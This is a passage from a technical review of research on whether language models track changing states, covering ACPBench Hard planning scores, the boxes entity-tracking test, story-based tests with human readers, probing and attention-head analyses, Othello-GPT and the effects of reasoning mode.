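| Board each of the seven cars at l0 | 0 | 0% | 75 of 84 |

An answer that leaves out one action is marked wrong, and so is one that lists seven impossible actions. Kokel and colleagues chose this rule because a planner with an incomplete list can miss solutions, and one with an impossible action on its list can produce invalid plans. The rule is less suitable for measuring whether a model understands preconditions. A solver that judged each of the 84 actions correctly 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get the complete list right only about 8% of the time. In practice errors aren't independent, since the ferry being full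 rules out all 40 boardings at once.

The third list shows another difficulty. The PDDL file includes the rule that a ferry can't sail to where it already is, but the English prompt doesn't. PlanBench's prompts include every precondition and effect, whereas in the main ACPBench Hard experiments the model had to infer some of them from a short description. When Kokel and colleagues added the PDDL to the prompt, DeepSeek V3 improved from 21% to 32% on applicability and from 76% to 88% on progression.

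### Scores by task and model

Each task has 130 questions, ten for each domain. Kokel and colleagues tested 15 models. Huang and colleagues later tested newer models with downloadable weights, including Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B and Google's Gemma 4 12B, both in reasoning mode. The table gives the percentage of open answers that were correct, and a dash means no reported score.

| Task | GPT-4o | DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek R1 | o1-mini | o1-preview | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3.5-27B | Gemma 4 12B |
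|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicability | 25 | 21 | 5 | 38 | 44 | 0 | 39 | 35 |
| Progression | 78 | 76 | 77 | 70 | 89 | 79 | 76 | 78 |
| Reachability | 32 | 32 | 24 | 60 | 66 | 68 | 57 | 47 |
| Action reachability | 1 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 12 | 13 | 7 | 8 |
| Validation | 62 | 56 | 53 | 78 | 26 | 70 | 93 | 93 |
| Justification | 54 | 65 | 52 | 44 | 46 | 5 | – | – |
| Landmarks | 29 | 12 | 20 | 38 | 56 | 49 | 54 | 58 |
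| Next action | 55 | 47 | 36 | 64 | 80 | 78 | – | – |

Models did best on progression overall, but even o1-preview missed some changes and invented others. It missed that stacking a block makes that block clear, which depends on the convention that a block in the hand isn't clear. It also failed at persistence when it claimed that a planetary rover empties its sample store by transmitting data about a rock.

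The 26% for o1-preview on validation probably understates its ability. In 86% of its wrong answers, it was off by exactly one position, so about 90% of all its answers were within one position of the right one. The answer key counts actions from zero, so a model that counts from one would make this mistake. That can't explain all of these errors, though, because some answers were too low and others too high.

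### Can models identify the possible actions?

In the abstract of *ACPBench Hard*, Kokel and colleagues write that models lack "even the most basic capability" of identifying which actions are possible. This claim doesn't fit their earlier results from tests that allowed models to reason step by step.

| Question format | GPT-4o, applicability | o1-preview, applicability | GPT-4o, progression | o1-preview, progression |
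|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 97% | 93% | 95% | 98% |
| Multiple choice | 89% | 95% | 90% | 96% |
| Open | 25% | 44% | 78% | 89% |

Both models could usually tell whether a given action was possible. When the questions became open-ended, their scores fell far more on applicability (listing the possible actions) than on progression (listing what an action changes). An action typically changes only a few facts, but a complete list of possible actions, as in ActionReasoningBench, requires checking every conceivable action.

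The results for o1-preview by domain show how much the length of the list matters. Each domain has ten questions per task.

| Domain | Possible actions, average | Complete lists (of 10) | Average overlap | Correct next actions (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldminer | 2.8 | 9 | 90% | 9 |
| Visitall | 2.8 | 9 | 90% | 8 |
| Grid | 4.0 | 10 | 100% | 9 |
| Blocksworld | 4.6 | 10 | 100% | 8 |
| Ferry | 5.0 | 5 | 50% | 10 |
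| Grippers | 6.1 | 0 | 0% | 1 |
| Rovers | 7.9 | 2 | 57% | 9 |
| Satellite | 8.0 | 2 | 29% | 8 |
| Floortile | 9.5 | 2 | 73% | 8 |
| Logistics | 9.5 | 2 | 20% | 8 |
| Depot | 9.7 | 3 | 54% | 8 |
| Swap | 37.8 | 3 | 63% | 9 |
| Alfworld | 66.2 | 0 | 20% | 9 |

o1-preview got 38 of 40 questions right in the four domains with the shortest lists, but only 19 of 90 in the other nine. In Floortile, the model's wrong lists still overlapped with the right ones by about two thirds on average, which fits the idea that it loses the point for a small mistake in a nearly correct list.

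Ferry, Grippers and Logistics don't fit it. There the average overlap equals the share of complete lists, so none of the 23 wrong answers can have contained a possible action. That is hard to explain as forgetfulness. In Logistics, o1-preview named a correct next action in eight of ten questions, and a correct next action is always a possible one. An answer would contain no possible actions if it broke off before the list began or put the names inside each action in the wrong order. Kokel and colleagues report few answers that their parser couldn't read, but a misordered action could still be readable. In Grippers, even the next-action score was below the two in ten expected from choosing randomly among possible actions, which also suggests a problem with notation or unstated rules.

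The data support only the narrower claim that these models can't reliably produce a *complete* list when it has more than about five entries. Even this failure may partly reflect how the test was run.

### Good plans and poor lists

These scores seem to conflict with the long valid plans that models have written in other tests, since every action in a valid plan has to be possible when it is taken. Part of the conflict disappears because the longest plans came from GPT-5 and the Gemini models, which Kokel and colleagues didn't test. The results for o1-preview are consistent in Blocksworld, where it solved nearly all of PlanBench's ordinary problems and listed the possible actions perfectly. DeepSeek R1's results are harder to reconcile, because it solved many of the competition tasks but got only 5% of the lists of possible actions right.

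Output limits probably explain much of R1's low score. Kokel and colleagues capped output at 1,000 tokens, or 4,000 for the GPT-OSS models. In their earlier study, o1-preview had no limit and used an average of 5,705 tokens on a multiple-choice question. The settings in their appendix also stop the output at the first blank line, which would cut off most written reasoning if those settings applied to R1. R1 scored below DeepSeek V3, which doesn't reason before answering, on six of the eight tasks. GPT-OSS 120B did reasonably well on closed questions, according to IBM's *ACPBench* website, yet it didn't produce one complete list. It can recognise at least some possible actions, since it got 78% of next actions right.

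Even when Huang and colleagues allowed Qwen3.5-27B up to 32,768 tokens before it answered, it listed the possible actions correctly in only 39% of cases. Across their models, applicability scores averaged 82% on yes-or-no questions, 79% on multiple choice and 16% on open questions. Progression scores averaged 85%, 83% and 46%. When Qwen3.5-27B worked with notes in files, most of its failures were real mistakes such as partial lists, not formatting errors.

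The demand for completeness is therefore the best-supported explanation. Someone writing a plan needs one suitable action at each step and can ignore the rest. In the ferry example, a plan to take c2 to l1 needs only the sailing, whether or not the planner noticed that c2 could also get off at l0. The validation scores also support this explanation. To find the first impossible action in a sequence, a model has to follow the state and check one action at a time, and Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 12B both did this correctly 93% of the time. Some of those items may be easier than they look, because the designers replaced an action in a valid plan at random and the replacement can seem out of place.

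Huang and colleagues also found signs that models hold more information about progression than their answers show. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to predict whether a proposed answer was valid. Across the Qwen3.5 models, the probe was right on 88% of progression samples. On 45% of progression samples, the probe was right and the model's own judgement was wrong. But the probe learned from labelled examples, so it may have picked up patterns that the model doesn't use.

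Huang and colleagues left out GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, partly because of cost, and neither team reports scores for GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4. It is still unknown whether the strongest current models can produce complete lists.

A model can answer the component questions well and still plan badly. Kokel and colleagues trained Granite 8B, a small IBM model, on closed questions from eight of the domains, including Blocksworld. Its score on new questions from those domains rose from 51% to 96% for yes-or-no questions and from 20% to 93% for multiple choice. On PlanBench's 600 Blocksworld problems, it produced 44 valid plans after training, up from 24.

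## Objects in boxes: tests of entity tracking

Most ACPBench questions give the current state, whereas a state-tracking test gives only a starting state and a history of actions. In *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, Kim and Schuster (2023) built a test of this kind using objects in boxes.

### Seven boxes, twelve operations

Each scenario has seven numbered boxes, which hold two objects each on average at the start and never more than three. The objects come from a list of 100 common nouns. A program then picks up to twelve operations at random, each of which puts new objects into a box, removes objects or moves them to another box. It picks only operations that are possible at that point, so the model never has to check preconditions.

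In one item, five operations follow the opening description. The glass goes from Box 6 to Box 4, a gift goes into Box 5, the guitar goes from Box 2 to Box 6, milk goes into Box 4, and the mirror and sheet come out of Box 3. The question is what Box 6 contains, and the answer is the guitar and the knife.

| Box | At the start | Operations on it | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | painting | 0 | painting |
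| 1 | bell | 0 | bell |
| 2 | guitar | 1 | nothing |
| 3 | egg, mirror, sheet | 1 | egg |
| 4 | chemical | 2 | chemical, glass, milk |
| 5 | disk, wire | 1 | disk, wire, gift |
| 6 | glass, knife | 2 | knife, guitar |

Each question covers one box, and an answer is correct only if it lists exactly the objects in that box, in any order. A full scenario has 91 questions, with one about each box before the first operation and after every operation.

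Because the contents are random, the fact that eggs often end up in bowls doesn't help a model. Kim and Schuster also left out any operation that empties a box, since a model could answer correctly from that instruction alone.

### Boxes that nothing happened to

They had found this flaw in a 2021 study in which Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Jacob Andreas gave two language models, T5 and BART, descriptions of seven beakers of coloured liquid, followed by instructions such as pouring or draining. A probe of the models' internal activations correctly predicted the contents of 75% to 76% of the beakers, which suggested that the models were tracking them.

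But each instruction affects at most two beakers. When Kim and Schuster reanalysed the results, 62.7% of the beakers were still in their initial state. Another 24.9% had been emptied, which can be predicted from the word "drain". The probe was right about 86.8% of these easy cases and only 3.1% of the rest. Kim and Schuster left open the possibility that T5 and BART can track entities, since the experiment could be at fault.

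In their own test, they grouped the questions by how many operations had affected the box. They also separated boxes that held their original contents from boxes that did not, since an object can go into a box and come out again. Their baseline picks up to three objects at random from the clauses that mention the box, which does much better than picking from all the objects in the text.

An average over all boxes can hide almost complete failure on the boxes that were changed. In *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024) gave the test to Llama 7B, a Meta model from 2023. It answered 28.7% of all questions correctly, but its accuracy was 97.9% for untouched boxes and 4.3% for the others. These figures imply that about a quarter of the questions concerned untouched boxes, and that nearly nine in ten of the model's correct answers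 came from them.

The same problem occurs in chess. *MET-Bench* (Cohen and Mooney, 2025) gave models a starting position and ten moves and asked for the final board. The table shows results for moves given as text. Claude Opus 4.5 ran in reasoning mode, and the other models answered directly.

| Answer | All squares correct | Changed squares correct | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the starting board | 74.9% | 0% | 0% |
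| GPT-4o-mini | 75.6% | 25.2% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 91.6% | 81.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 96.1% | 90.0% | 18.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99.9% | 100.0% | 97.0% |

GPT-4o-mini did barely better than copying overall, although it got a quarter of the changed squares right. It must therefore have failed to carry over some of the squares that hadn't changed, about one in thirteen judging by the figures.

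### Early results and the effect of code

Kim and Schuster first had models answer without writing intermediate steps. Flan-T5, a Google model with up to 3 billion parameters, mostly repeated the boxes' initial contents. The original GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did the same, though the operations sometimes caused it to get even the initial contents wrong. Of these models, only GPT-3.5 consistently beat the baseline when the contents had changed. It was still right more than a quarter of the time after seven operations on the same box. GPT-4 did considerably better, but its accuracy also fell as operations accumulated.

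A harder version includes instructions that don't name the objects, such as moving "the contents of Box 2", so the model has to track what was in the box. GPT-3.5 could follow some of these, but its accuracy soon approached the baseline as the number of operations grew.

Smaller models could learn the task. After training on similar scenarios, T5 was nearly perfect at it. When its training examples had at most two operations each, it still got over 45% right on longer sequences. Its accuracy dropped sharply when the test described the same operations in different words, so what it learned depended partly on the phrasing.

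Kim and Schuster suspected that training on code explained why GPT-3.5 tracked entities better than GPT-3, because writing or predicting code requires following the values of variables. Every GPT-3.5 model they tested, including one that had not been trained on human feedback, had been trained on code and did better than the GPT-3 models. OpenAI had published too little about its models to show whether this explanation was right.

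The 2024 study compared open models with versions of them trained further on code. The extra code clearly helped Llama 2 13B and 70B and DeepSeek 7B, but the gains were small for Llama 2 7B and Gemma 8B. Extra mathematics gave no consistent benefit. On boxes with at least one operation, Code Llama 34B scored 45.5% and a version trained further on mathematics scored 47.9%. The best model overall, Code Llama 70B-instruct, reached 64.9%.

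These comparisons are good evidence that further training on code raised scores on this test, but weaker evidence that only code could have done so. None of the pairs included a model trained on the same amount of extra ordinary text, and some of the mathematical datasets were far smaller than the code datasets.

Later models do better, but the task is still hard for them unless they write out the steps. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 70B a reworded version of the test with two solved examples. The model got 91.3% right after one operation on the box and 57.3% after seven. Without instructions or examples, it got only 28.8% right after one operation. Tang and colleagues conclude that models gather the relevant facts once they reach the question, rather than updating the boxes after each operation.

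Models can track objects much better when they write out their steps. Cohen and Mooney also tested a shell game, in which a ball starts under one of three cups and the model reads a list of ten swaps. GPT-4o picked the right cup 33.0% of the time when it answered directly, no better than guessing, and 98.2% of the time when it worked step by step. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 were right every time in reasoning mode. The early scores on the boxes task are therefore weak evidence of what current models can do when they write out their steps. None of the studies of boxes, chess or cups tested GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4.

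### Short stories and timed readers

In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) objected that the boxes test is more like running a program than reading, and that nobody had measured how well people do. They wrote templates for short stories about someone tidying a room, at five levels of complexity.

| Level | Objects | Places |
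|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 |

In one level-4 story, Mia puts a pen into a small box and notices a coin in a drawer. She moves the coin to a basket, finds a wallet there and puts the wallet into the small box. The question is where the coin is, and the answer is the basket.

Forty-eight native English speakers read stories from the first four levels. They had 40 seconds for each story and 15 seconds to read and answer the question. In half of the trials they had to recall the place, and in the other half they chose between two options. They scored 75.3% on recall and 79.3% on choice. From level 1 to level 4, their accuracy fell from 87.2% to 65.0% on recall and from 89.0% to 76.0% on choice.

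Models did two versions of the task. In one, they had to name the object's location in a single word, with no reasoning. In the other, Drożdż and Heilbron compared the probabilities that each model assigned to two continuations of the story, only one of which took the object from the right place. The second version works with small models that can't reliably follow instructions.

On the probability task, the accuracy of the Pythia models, a set of open research models, rose steadily from 53.5% at 70 million parameters to 89.6% at 12 billion. Drożdż and Heilbron report human-level accuracy from 410 million parameters upward. Two much larger models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, scored close to the maximum at every level on both tasks.

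The result for the small model depends on the format. Pythia models did no better than chance when they had to name the place. The OLMo 2 models trained to follow instructions had an accuracy of 55.3% on that task at 1 billion parameters, 65.6% at 13 billion and 93.5% at 32 billion. People averaged 75.3%, but they didn't attempt level 5, which the models' averages include.

### Recency, invented words and a squid in a drawer

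More complex stories are also longer, so readers might forget objects that appeared early. To check this, Drożdż and Heilbron varied which object the question asked about. The object's position in the story had no significant effect on people's accuracy, while the effect of complexity remained. This makes recency an unlikely explanation, but stories with more objects are still longer overall.

A model might also answer that a key is in a box because keys are often in boxes. To test for this, the models, but not the human participants, were also given versions of the stories with invented words, such as "pothlard" for "postcard", and with implausible objects, such as a squid, a volcano or happiness. The models assigned these versions probabilities at least 100 million times lower, but their accuracy stayed within three percentage points of their accuracy on the ordinary stories. This is strong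 evidence that the models didn't rely on what the objects usually do.

These controls leave a possible shortcut in the probability task. In three of the seven example items for levels 1 to 4, the wrong continuation takes the object from a place that the story never mentioned. A model that simply assigns higher probability to words it has already seen would choose correctly on those items. The near-chance score of the smallest Pythia model suggests that this tendency alone doesn't raise scores much, and the level 5 examples mention all four places.

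Probability scores have already misled researchers on the boxes test. *BabyLM*, a contest for models that train on at most 100 million words, includes a version of it. According to *Augustinian BabyLM* (2026), untrained models score about 42% on this version, far above nominal chance. Scores were also lowest for untouched boxes and highest after five operations, the reverse of the real order of difficulty. This is probably because some answers get higher probabilities for their length or the frequency of their words. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) treats these scores as supplementary because they seem noisier than others. Drożdż and Heilbron reduce the risk by using two continuations of similar length and wording, but they don't report a score for an untrained model.

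### Why the boxes are harder than the stories

Results from the two tests seem to conflict on how large a model has to be to track entities. On the boxes, Llama 2 7B did no better than the baseline once an operation had affected the box, while a model with less than a tenth as many parameters matched people on the stories. The difference persists in larger models. Llama 3.3 70B scored near the maximum on the stories, while the closely related Llama 3.1 70B got just over half of the boxes right after seven operations.

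Much of the difference comes from what the solver has to find, which is an object's location in the stories and a box's contents in the boxes test. In the example stories, the last sentence about moving the object also gives its final location. A reader can find that sentence and ignore the rest, even in a level-5 story. For Box 4 in the item above, the solver has to find the chemical, the glass and the milk in three different sentences and check that none was later removed. As in ACPBench's open questions, one miss makes the whole answer wrong.

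A task can be hard even when it only asks where one object is. In the shell game, the question is about the ball, but the description of each swap mentions only the two cups involved. The solver has to know where the ball was before each swap, so it can't skip to the last relevant sentence. GPT-4o performed at chance level when it answered without writing out steps, even though the game has only three possible answers.

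The stories also contain few moves. In the examples, each object goes into at most two places, and many go into only one, whereas a box can undergo seven operations. The stories are therefore evidence that small models can connect an object with its latest place in a short text, but not that they can keep a whole state up to date through a long series of changes.

The human scores also need careful interpretation. About one answer in eight was wrong at level 1, where the story has a single object that goes into a single place. The task is so easy that these errors probably come from lapses of attention under time pressure. The averages also leave out participants who scored below 50% on a task, which makes people look slightly better. Kim and Schuster didn't formally test people, but they had no trouble with their own box tasks when they could reread the text. The larger models beat people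 who were reading quickly, but nobody has compared the models with people who had time to reread the text and check their answers against it.

The stories don't settle whether models need code either, because both Pythia and OLMo 2 had code in their training data, as Drożdż and Heilbron acknowledge. A direct test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one with code and one with the same amount of ordinary text in its place, and evaluate both on the stories and the boxes.

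## How models arrive at the contents of a box

A model could answer a question about Box 1 in two ways. It could update a list of all seven boxes after every operation, as a planning program does, then look up Box 1. Or it could pick out the relevant operations only after the question names a box. Tang and colleagues looked for signs of each method inside three models that answered without writing out steps: CodeLlama-13B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-70B. They worked mostly on CodeLlama-13B because such experiments take a lot of computation on larger models.

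Their example starts with an apple in Box 0, a peach in Box 1, a clock and a jar in Box 2, and one object in each of the other four boxes. A watch then goes into Box 1, the jar comes out of Box 2, and the apple moves from Box 0 to Box 1. The model has to continue the words "Box 1 contains the", and the correct answer is the peach, the watch and the apple. Every earlier sentence names the object before the box, so the model can't find an earlier "Box 1 contains" and copy the next words.

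### What a linear probe measures

A language model turns each word into a long list of numbers, its activations, and passes them through a stack of layers that change them. A *linear probe* multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get an answer, such as "the peach is in Box 1". Researchers fit the weights on examples where they know the answer, then test the probe on new ones. A weighted sum can't compute much, so a successful probe is evidence that the activations already contain the information in a simple form, though the model may not use it. If a probe fails, the information may still be present in a form that a weighted sum can't extract.

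For each of the 100 objects in the test, Tang and colleagues trained probes on the activations at the final "the", just before the model names an object. They trained local probes to predict whether the object was in the queried box, and global probes to predict which of the seven boxes it was in, if any.

### No running record of the boxes

For objects that the text mentioned, the local probes reached nearly 0.9 accuracy in CodeLlama-13B, while the global probes stayed below 0.3. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern. These scores are the main evidence for Tang and colleagues' conclusion that the models keep no running record of all the boxes.

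The figure of 0.9 is less impressive than it looks because an object can be in only one of seven boxes. A probe that always answered "not in this box" would be right about 86% of the time if the questions covered all boxes equally. Tang and colleagues give two more informative measures for CodeLlama-13B at three points in the text: the share of the objects in the box that the probe found, and how often it was right when it placed an object there.

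| Where the probe read the activations | Accuracy | Objects in the box that it found | Correct when it placed an object in the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box number in each operation | 88% | 29% | 13% |
| Box number in the question | 77% | 36% | 9% |
| Final "the" | 89% | 63% | 57% |

The probe at the box number in each operation predicted that box's contents up to that point. It was almost as accurate as the probe at the final "the", but it identified less than half as many of the objects. This difference in objects identified is better evidence than the accuracy figures that the model works out the contents only at the end.

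The low global score also fits this explanation. A probe that could locate only the objects in the queried box and guessed the rest would be correct about 27% of the time.

One weakness is that the probes at the operations read only the last layer, and some information about operations is easier to read in earlier layers. Tang and colleagues also trained probes to report every pairing of object and box up to that point, including removals, but these probes did little better than guessing.

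The earlier contents of the box and its final contents became readable in about the same layers, which suggests that the model combines the relevant operations in parallel at the final word. If it went through them in order, one layer after another, the earlier contents should be readable in earlier layers than the final contents. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li et al., 2025) found that models trained on permutations behave differently.

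### How "put" connects an object to a box

To find out how the models use the operations, Tang and colleagues studied their attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. They ran CodeLlama-13B on a text and on a copy with different objects, then replaced the output of one head at a time with its output from the other run. If this changed the score of the correct object, the head mattered. For "Put the watch into Box 1", followed by a question about Box 1, they describe four steps:

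1. At the "1" in the operation, heads in early layers record where the watch comes in the order of objects in the text.
2. At the "1" in the question, heads in the middle layers find the earlier "1" and copy that position.
3. At the final "the", other heads in the middle layers pick up the position from the question.
4. In later layers, heads at the final "the" use the position to find the watch, and they raise its score as the next word.

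Until the last step, the model passes on the object's position in the text rather than the word "watch". Tang and colleagues confirmed this with two texts. In the first, an apple started in Box 1 and jade in Box 2, and the operations then put a map in Box 3 and a photo in Box 1, so Box 1 held the apple and the photo. In the second text, the objects in Box 1 came second in the opening description and first among the operations. When they copied middle-layer activations from the second text into the first, the model predicted the jade and the map, which held those positions in the first text.

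The model handles an opening description such as "The peach is in Box 1" similarly. It attaches the object's position to the box number, although the early steps use mostly different heads. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) describes a related mechanism for stories in which characters don't see each other's actions. The model labels characters, objects and states by their order of appearance, then uses these labels to retrieve the information it needs to answer a question.

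This account explains how the model finds one object better than it explains how the model lists several. After a single "put", CodeLlama-13B named a correct object first in 91% of cases but gave the full contents in only 19%. It often named either the original objects or the new one, but rarely both.

### How "remove" marks the object itself

Removal is harder to study because the model has to leave something out. The word "jar" stays in the text after the jar is removed from Box 2, but the model must not name it when listing the box's contents.

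Tang and colleagues compared each object's score when the text included a removal with its score when the text did not. Adding a removal raised the scores of most objects in the text, but the removed object gained least and so fell in the ranking. It also fell, but by less, when the question was about a box other than the one it was removed from.

Tang and colleagues then trained 700 probes, one for each pairing of an object and a box, to tell whether the object had never been in the box, was there now or had been removed. In the sentence "Remove the jar from Box 2", the probes could detect the removal at both "jar" and "2". To find out which of these the model used, the researchers erased the part of the activations that the probes relied on. The model named the jar again when they erased it at "jar" but not when they erased it at "2", even though the probes were more accurate at "2".

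The model therefore has information about which box the jar left, but doesn't use it to suppress the jar. It uses a mark on the jar itself, which applies to every box. In frame-problem terms, removing the jar should change only one fluent, "the jar is in Box 2", and leave facts about other boxes unchanged, but the mark can suppress any true fact about the jar.

When an object is moved, the model uses both mechanisms. It puts a removal mark on the object and connects the object to its new box. If the mark always prevented the model from naming an object, the model would also leave moved objects out of their new boxes' contents, so the new connection must sometimes outweigh the mark.

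### Three tests the original could not provide

The original boxes test couldn't expose this shortcut because its texts followed three rules. Objects only leave boxes they are in, no two boxes contain the same kind of object, and "put" always introduces a new object. Under these rules, an object that leaves a box without moving to another is no longer in any box, so it is always correct not to name it.

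Tang and colleagues broke each rule in turn and wrote 300 texts for each case. They predicted that the models would wrongly leave out the marked object. The table gives shortened examples without the other boxes. An answer fails if it leaves out the hat, the remaining pill or the returned peach.

| Text | Correct answer | Failures, CodeLlama-13B | Failures, Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hat is in Box 3. Remove the hat from Box 0. | Box 3 contains the hat | 84% | 49% |
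| A pill is in Box 0. A jar and a pill are in Box 3. Remove the pill from Box 0. | Box 3 contains the jar and the pill | 56% | 27% |
| An apple is in Box 0 and a peach in Box 1. Remove the peach from Box 1. Put the peach in Box 0. | Box 0 contains the apple and the peach | 62% | 1% |

The pill test is the clearest because nothing about its instruction suggests a mistake. Box 0 does contain a pill, and the text gives no reason to think that the other pill has gone. The hat instruction is impossible to carry out, so a reader might reasonably assume that the writer meant Box 3.

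Contrary to the prediction, Llama-3.1-70B left out the peach in only 1% of cases. In the larger model, a later "put" seems able to override the removal mark. The model still has trouble when no later operation in the text corrects the mark.

CodeLlama-13B often gives incomplete lists even when nothing is removed in the text, so some of its failures may have another cause. To check whether the mark caused the failures, Tang and colleagues cancelled it at the object's name in the texts where the model had failed. The table shows how often the model then listed the missing object.

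| Test | Repaired, CodeLlama-13B | Repaired, Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Hat removed from the wrong box | 66% | 59% |
| Pill in two boxes | 73% | 74% |
| Peach removed and put back | 24% | 50% |

The mark therefore accounts for most of the failures with the hat and the pill. With the peach, CodeLlama-13B also has to put two operations in the right order, and cancelling the mark doesn't help with that. The 50% for Llama-3.1-70B comes from at most four texts, because the model almost never failed there.

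These rates are somewhat inflated because they come from the single layer that gave the best result. Cancelling the mark is also impractical as a repair because it makes correctly removed objects reappear too, so someone would have to know in advance which removals to cancel.

### Evidence from other models

Tang and colleagues repeated the ranking comparison on Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models. In most, a removed object fell in the ranking even when the question was about another box. Training on code is probably not the cause, since the pattern also appeared in Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B, which they list as models trained without code. The pattern was not clear in Llama-2-7B.

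Solved examples in the prompt may also affect the results. In CodeLlama-13B, a removal most affected objects near the queried box. This effect of distance largely disappeared when the prompt included two solved examples, though it persisted in Gemma-2-9B. The three new tests used prompts without solved examples. Llama-3.1-70B does worst on the ordinary test with this format, so its failure rates on the new tests might be lower with examples.

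*A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) is the closest independent study. It uses Gemma-2-9B, Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. In its main test, a rabbit is in Box R, a sock is in Box S and a toy is in Box T. Boxes R and S then swap contents, and the model has to output what is in Box R.

If the models updated the boxes immediately, the new arrangement should be present in the activations at the end of the swap sentence. Oh and Demberg tested this in Gemma-2-9B by copying activations from a text with a different arrangement. Copying them at the end of the swap had only a limited effect, while copying them just before the answer had a stronger effect for questions about all three boxes. They conclude that the model leaves the sock connected to S and looks it up there when the question asks about R.

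A small part of the network does most of this computation. When Oh and Demberg left only 38 of the 672 attention heads in Gemma-2-9B working normally, it still answered 89% of questions correctly, compared with 34% for random sets of the same size. The details varied between models, including how the heads that redirect the search worked in Gemma and Llama. The study supports the finding that models work out the change when asked, but it doesn't test the removal mark, because it used swaps, which don't remove anything.

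### Boards inside game-playing models

Models trained on games seem to be a counterexample. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from the board game Othello, in which each move places a disc and flips any opposing discs trapped in a line. The training data included neither the board nor the rules. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the move it ranked highest was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

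Memorised games can't explain this result. Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves and left every game that began with it out of the training data, and the error rate was still only 0.02%.

They then tried to read the board from the model's activations. Linear probes identified at most about 80% of the squares correctly, while more complex probes reached 98%. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the complex probes may have computed the board themselves rather than read it from the activations.

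The linear probes had failed because they were trained on the wrong categories, black and white. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, instead labelled discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. Accuracy rose from 75% to 99.6%.

They also changed the activations so that one disc appeared to have flipped. The model's predictions then closely matched the legal moves on the edited board, with an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the change. The model was therefore using the board that the probe had found.

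As this history suggests, the models might record the boxes' contents in a form the global probes couldn't read, since those probes looked for box numbers and the models connect objects to boxes partly by their order in the text. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026) makes the related point that a word's activations can help the model find a value even if no probe can read the value there. The swap experiment copied activations, which doesn't require any guess about how the model stores the boxes, and it found no complete updated arrangement at the end of the swap either.

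The difference more likely comes from when each model needs the state. Othello-GPT has to predict a legal move at every turn, and whether a move is legal depends on the discs already on the board. In the boxes test, the contents hardly affect the next word until the question comes. Tang and colleagues suggest that naming objects explicitly in each operation also makes it easier for a model to delay working out the contents.

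*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) provides some support for this explanation. In its experiments, ordinary language models read long sequences of symbols from a process with hidden states, where each symbol depended on the current state. Linear probes could recover the probabilities of the hidden states throughout the later part of the sequence. Ordinary language models can therefore represent a changing state as they read, at least when doing so helps them predict the next symbol.

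Even Othello-GPT may compute the board from scratch after each move instead of updating the previous one. Nanda and colleagues point out that this kind of network has no loop that feeds its previous board into the next calculation. Its attention heads collect the earlier moves, and its layers compute the board from them each time. In the second half of the game, the model often identified the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board, so it seems to have ways of finding them that don't depend on the complete board.

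A model may play illegal moves even if a probe can read the board from its internal state. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) describes searches for sequences that would lead game-trained models to make illegal moves. Some of the searches were designed to do this by making the probe misread the board. When these searches produced illegal moves, a wrong board reading was usually not the cause.

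The training games also matter. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reports that Vafa and colleagues found that a version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games could accept a move after one opening but reject it after another that led to the same board. Such a model doesn't treat the same board as the same state, even if a probe can read the board.

### What changes when a model reasons first

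The models in the box and swap experiments had to answer immediately, without writing out reasoning steps. Tang and colleagues suggest that reasoning mode helps because each mark then has to last over a shorter stretch of text. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) reports evidence that models also maintain and update an internal state while they write these steps.

*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) tested two newer models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, with reasoning on and off. The models had to move unlocked files without touching locked ones. Occasionally, a message announced that a file's lock state had changed, without giving the new state.

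| Model | Attempts on locked files, no reasoning | Attempts on locked files, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 22.8% | 1.4–2.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 15.2% | 3.4–4.8% |

The percentages are shares of all attempts to move or delete a file that was still waiting to be archived. The ranges come from varying how much earlier reasoning stayed in the prompt. Most of the improvement came from reasoning just before an action and remained when Mouseli and Moayedi deleted all earlier reasoning.

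When Qwen3-8B didn't reason, linear probes on it scored between 0.83 and 0.97 for locks that hadn't changed since the text last gave their state, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probes scored between 0.47 and 0.69 when one or more later changes had made the stated value wrong. This fits the finding that models don't keep their record up to date as they read.

But outdated information doesn't explain most of the mistakes. When Qwen3-8B ran without reasoning, 106 of its 112 attempts on locked log files involved files whose locks hadn't changed since the text last described them as locked. When asked directly about locks that hadn't changed, the model almost always answered correctly. It could report that a file was locked and still act as if it were unlocked, much as CodeLlama-13B carries information about which box an object left but doesn't use that information.

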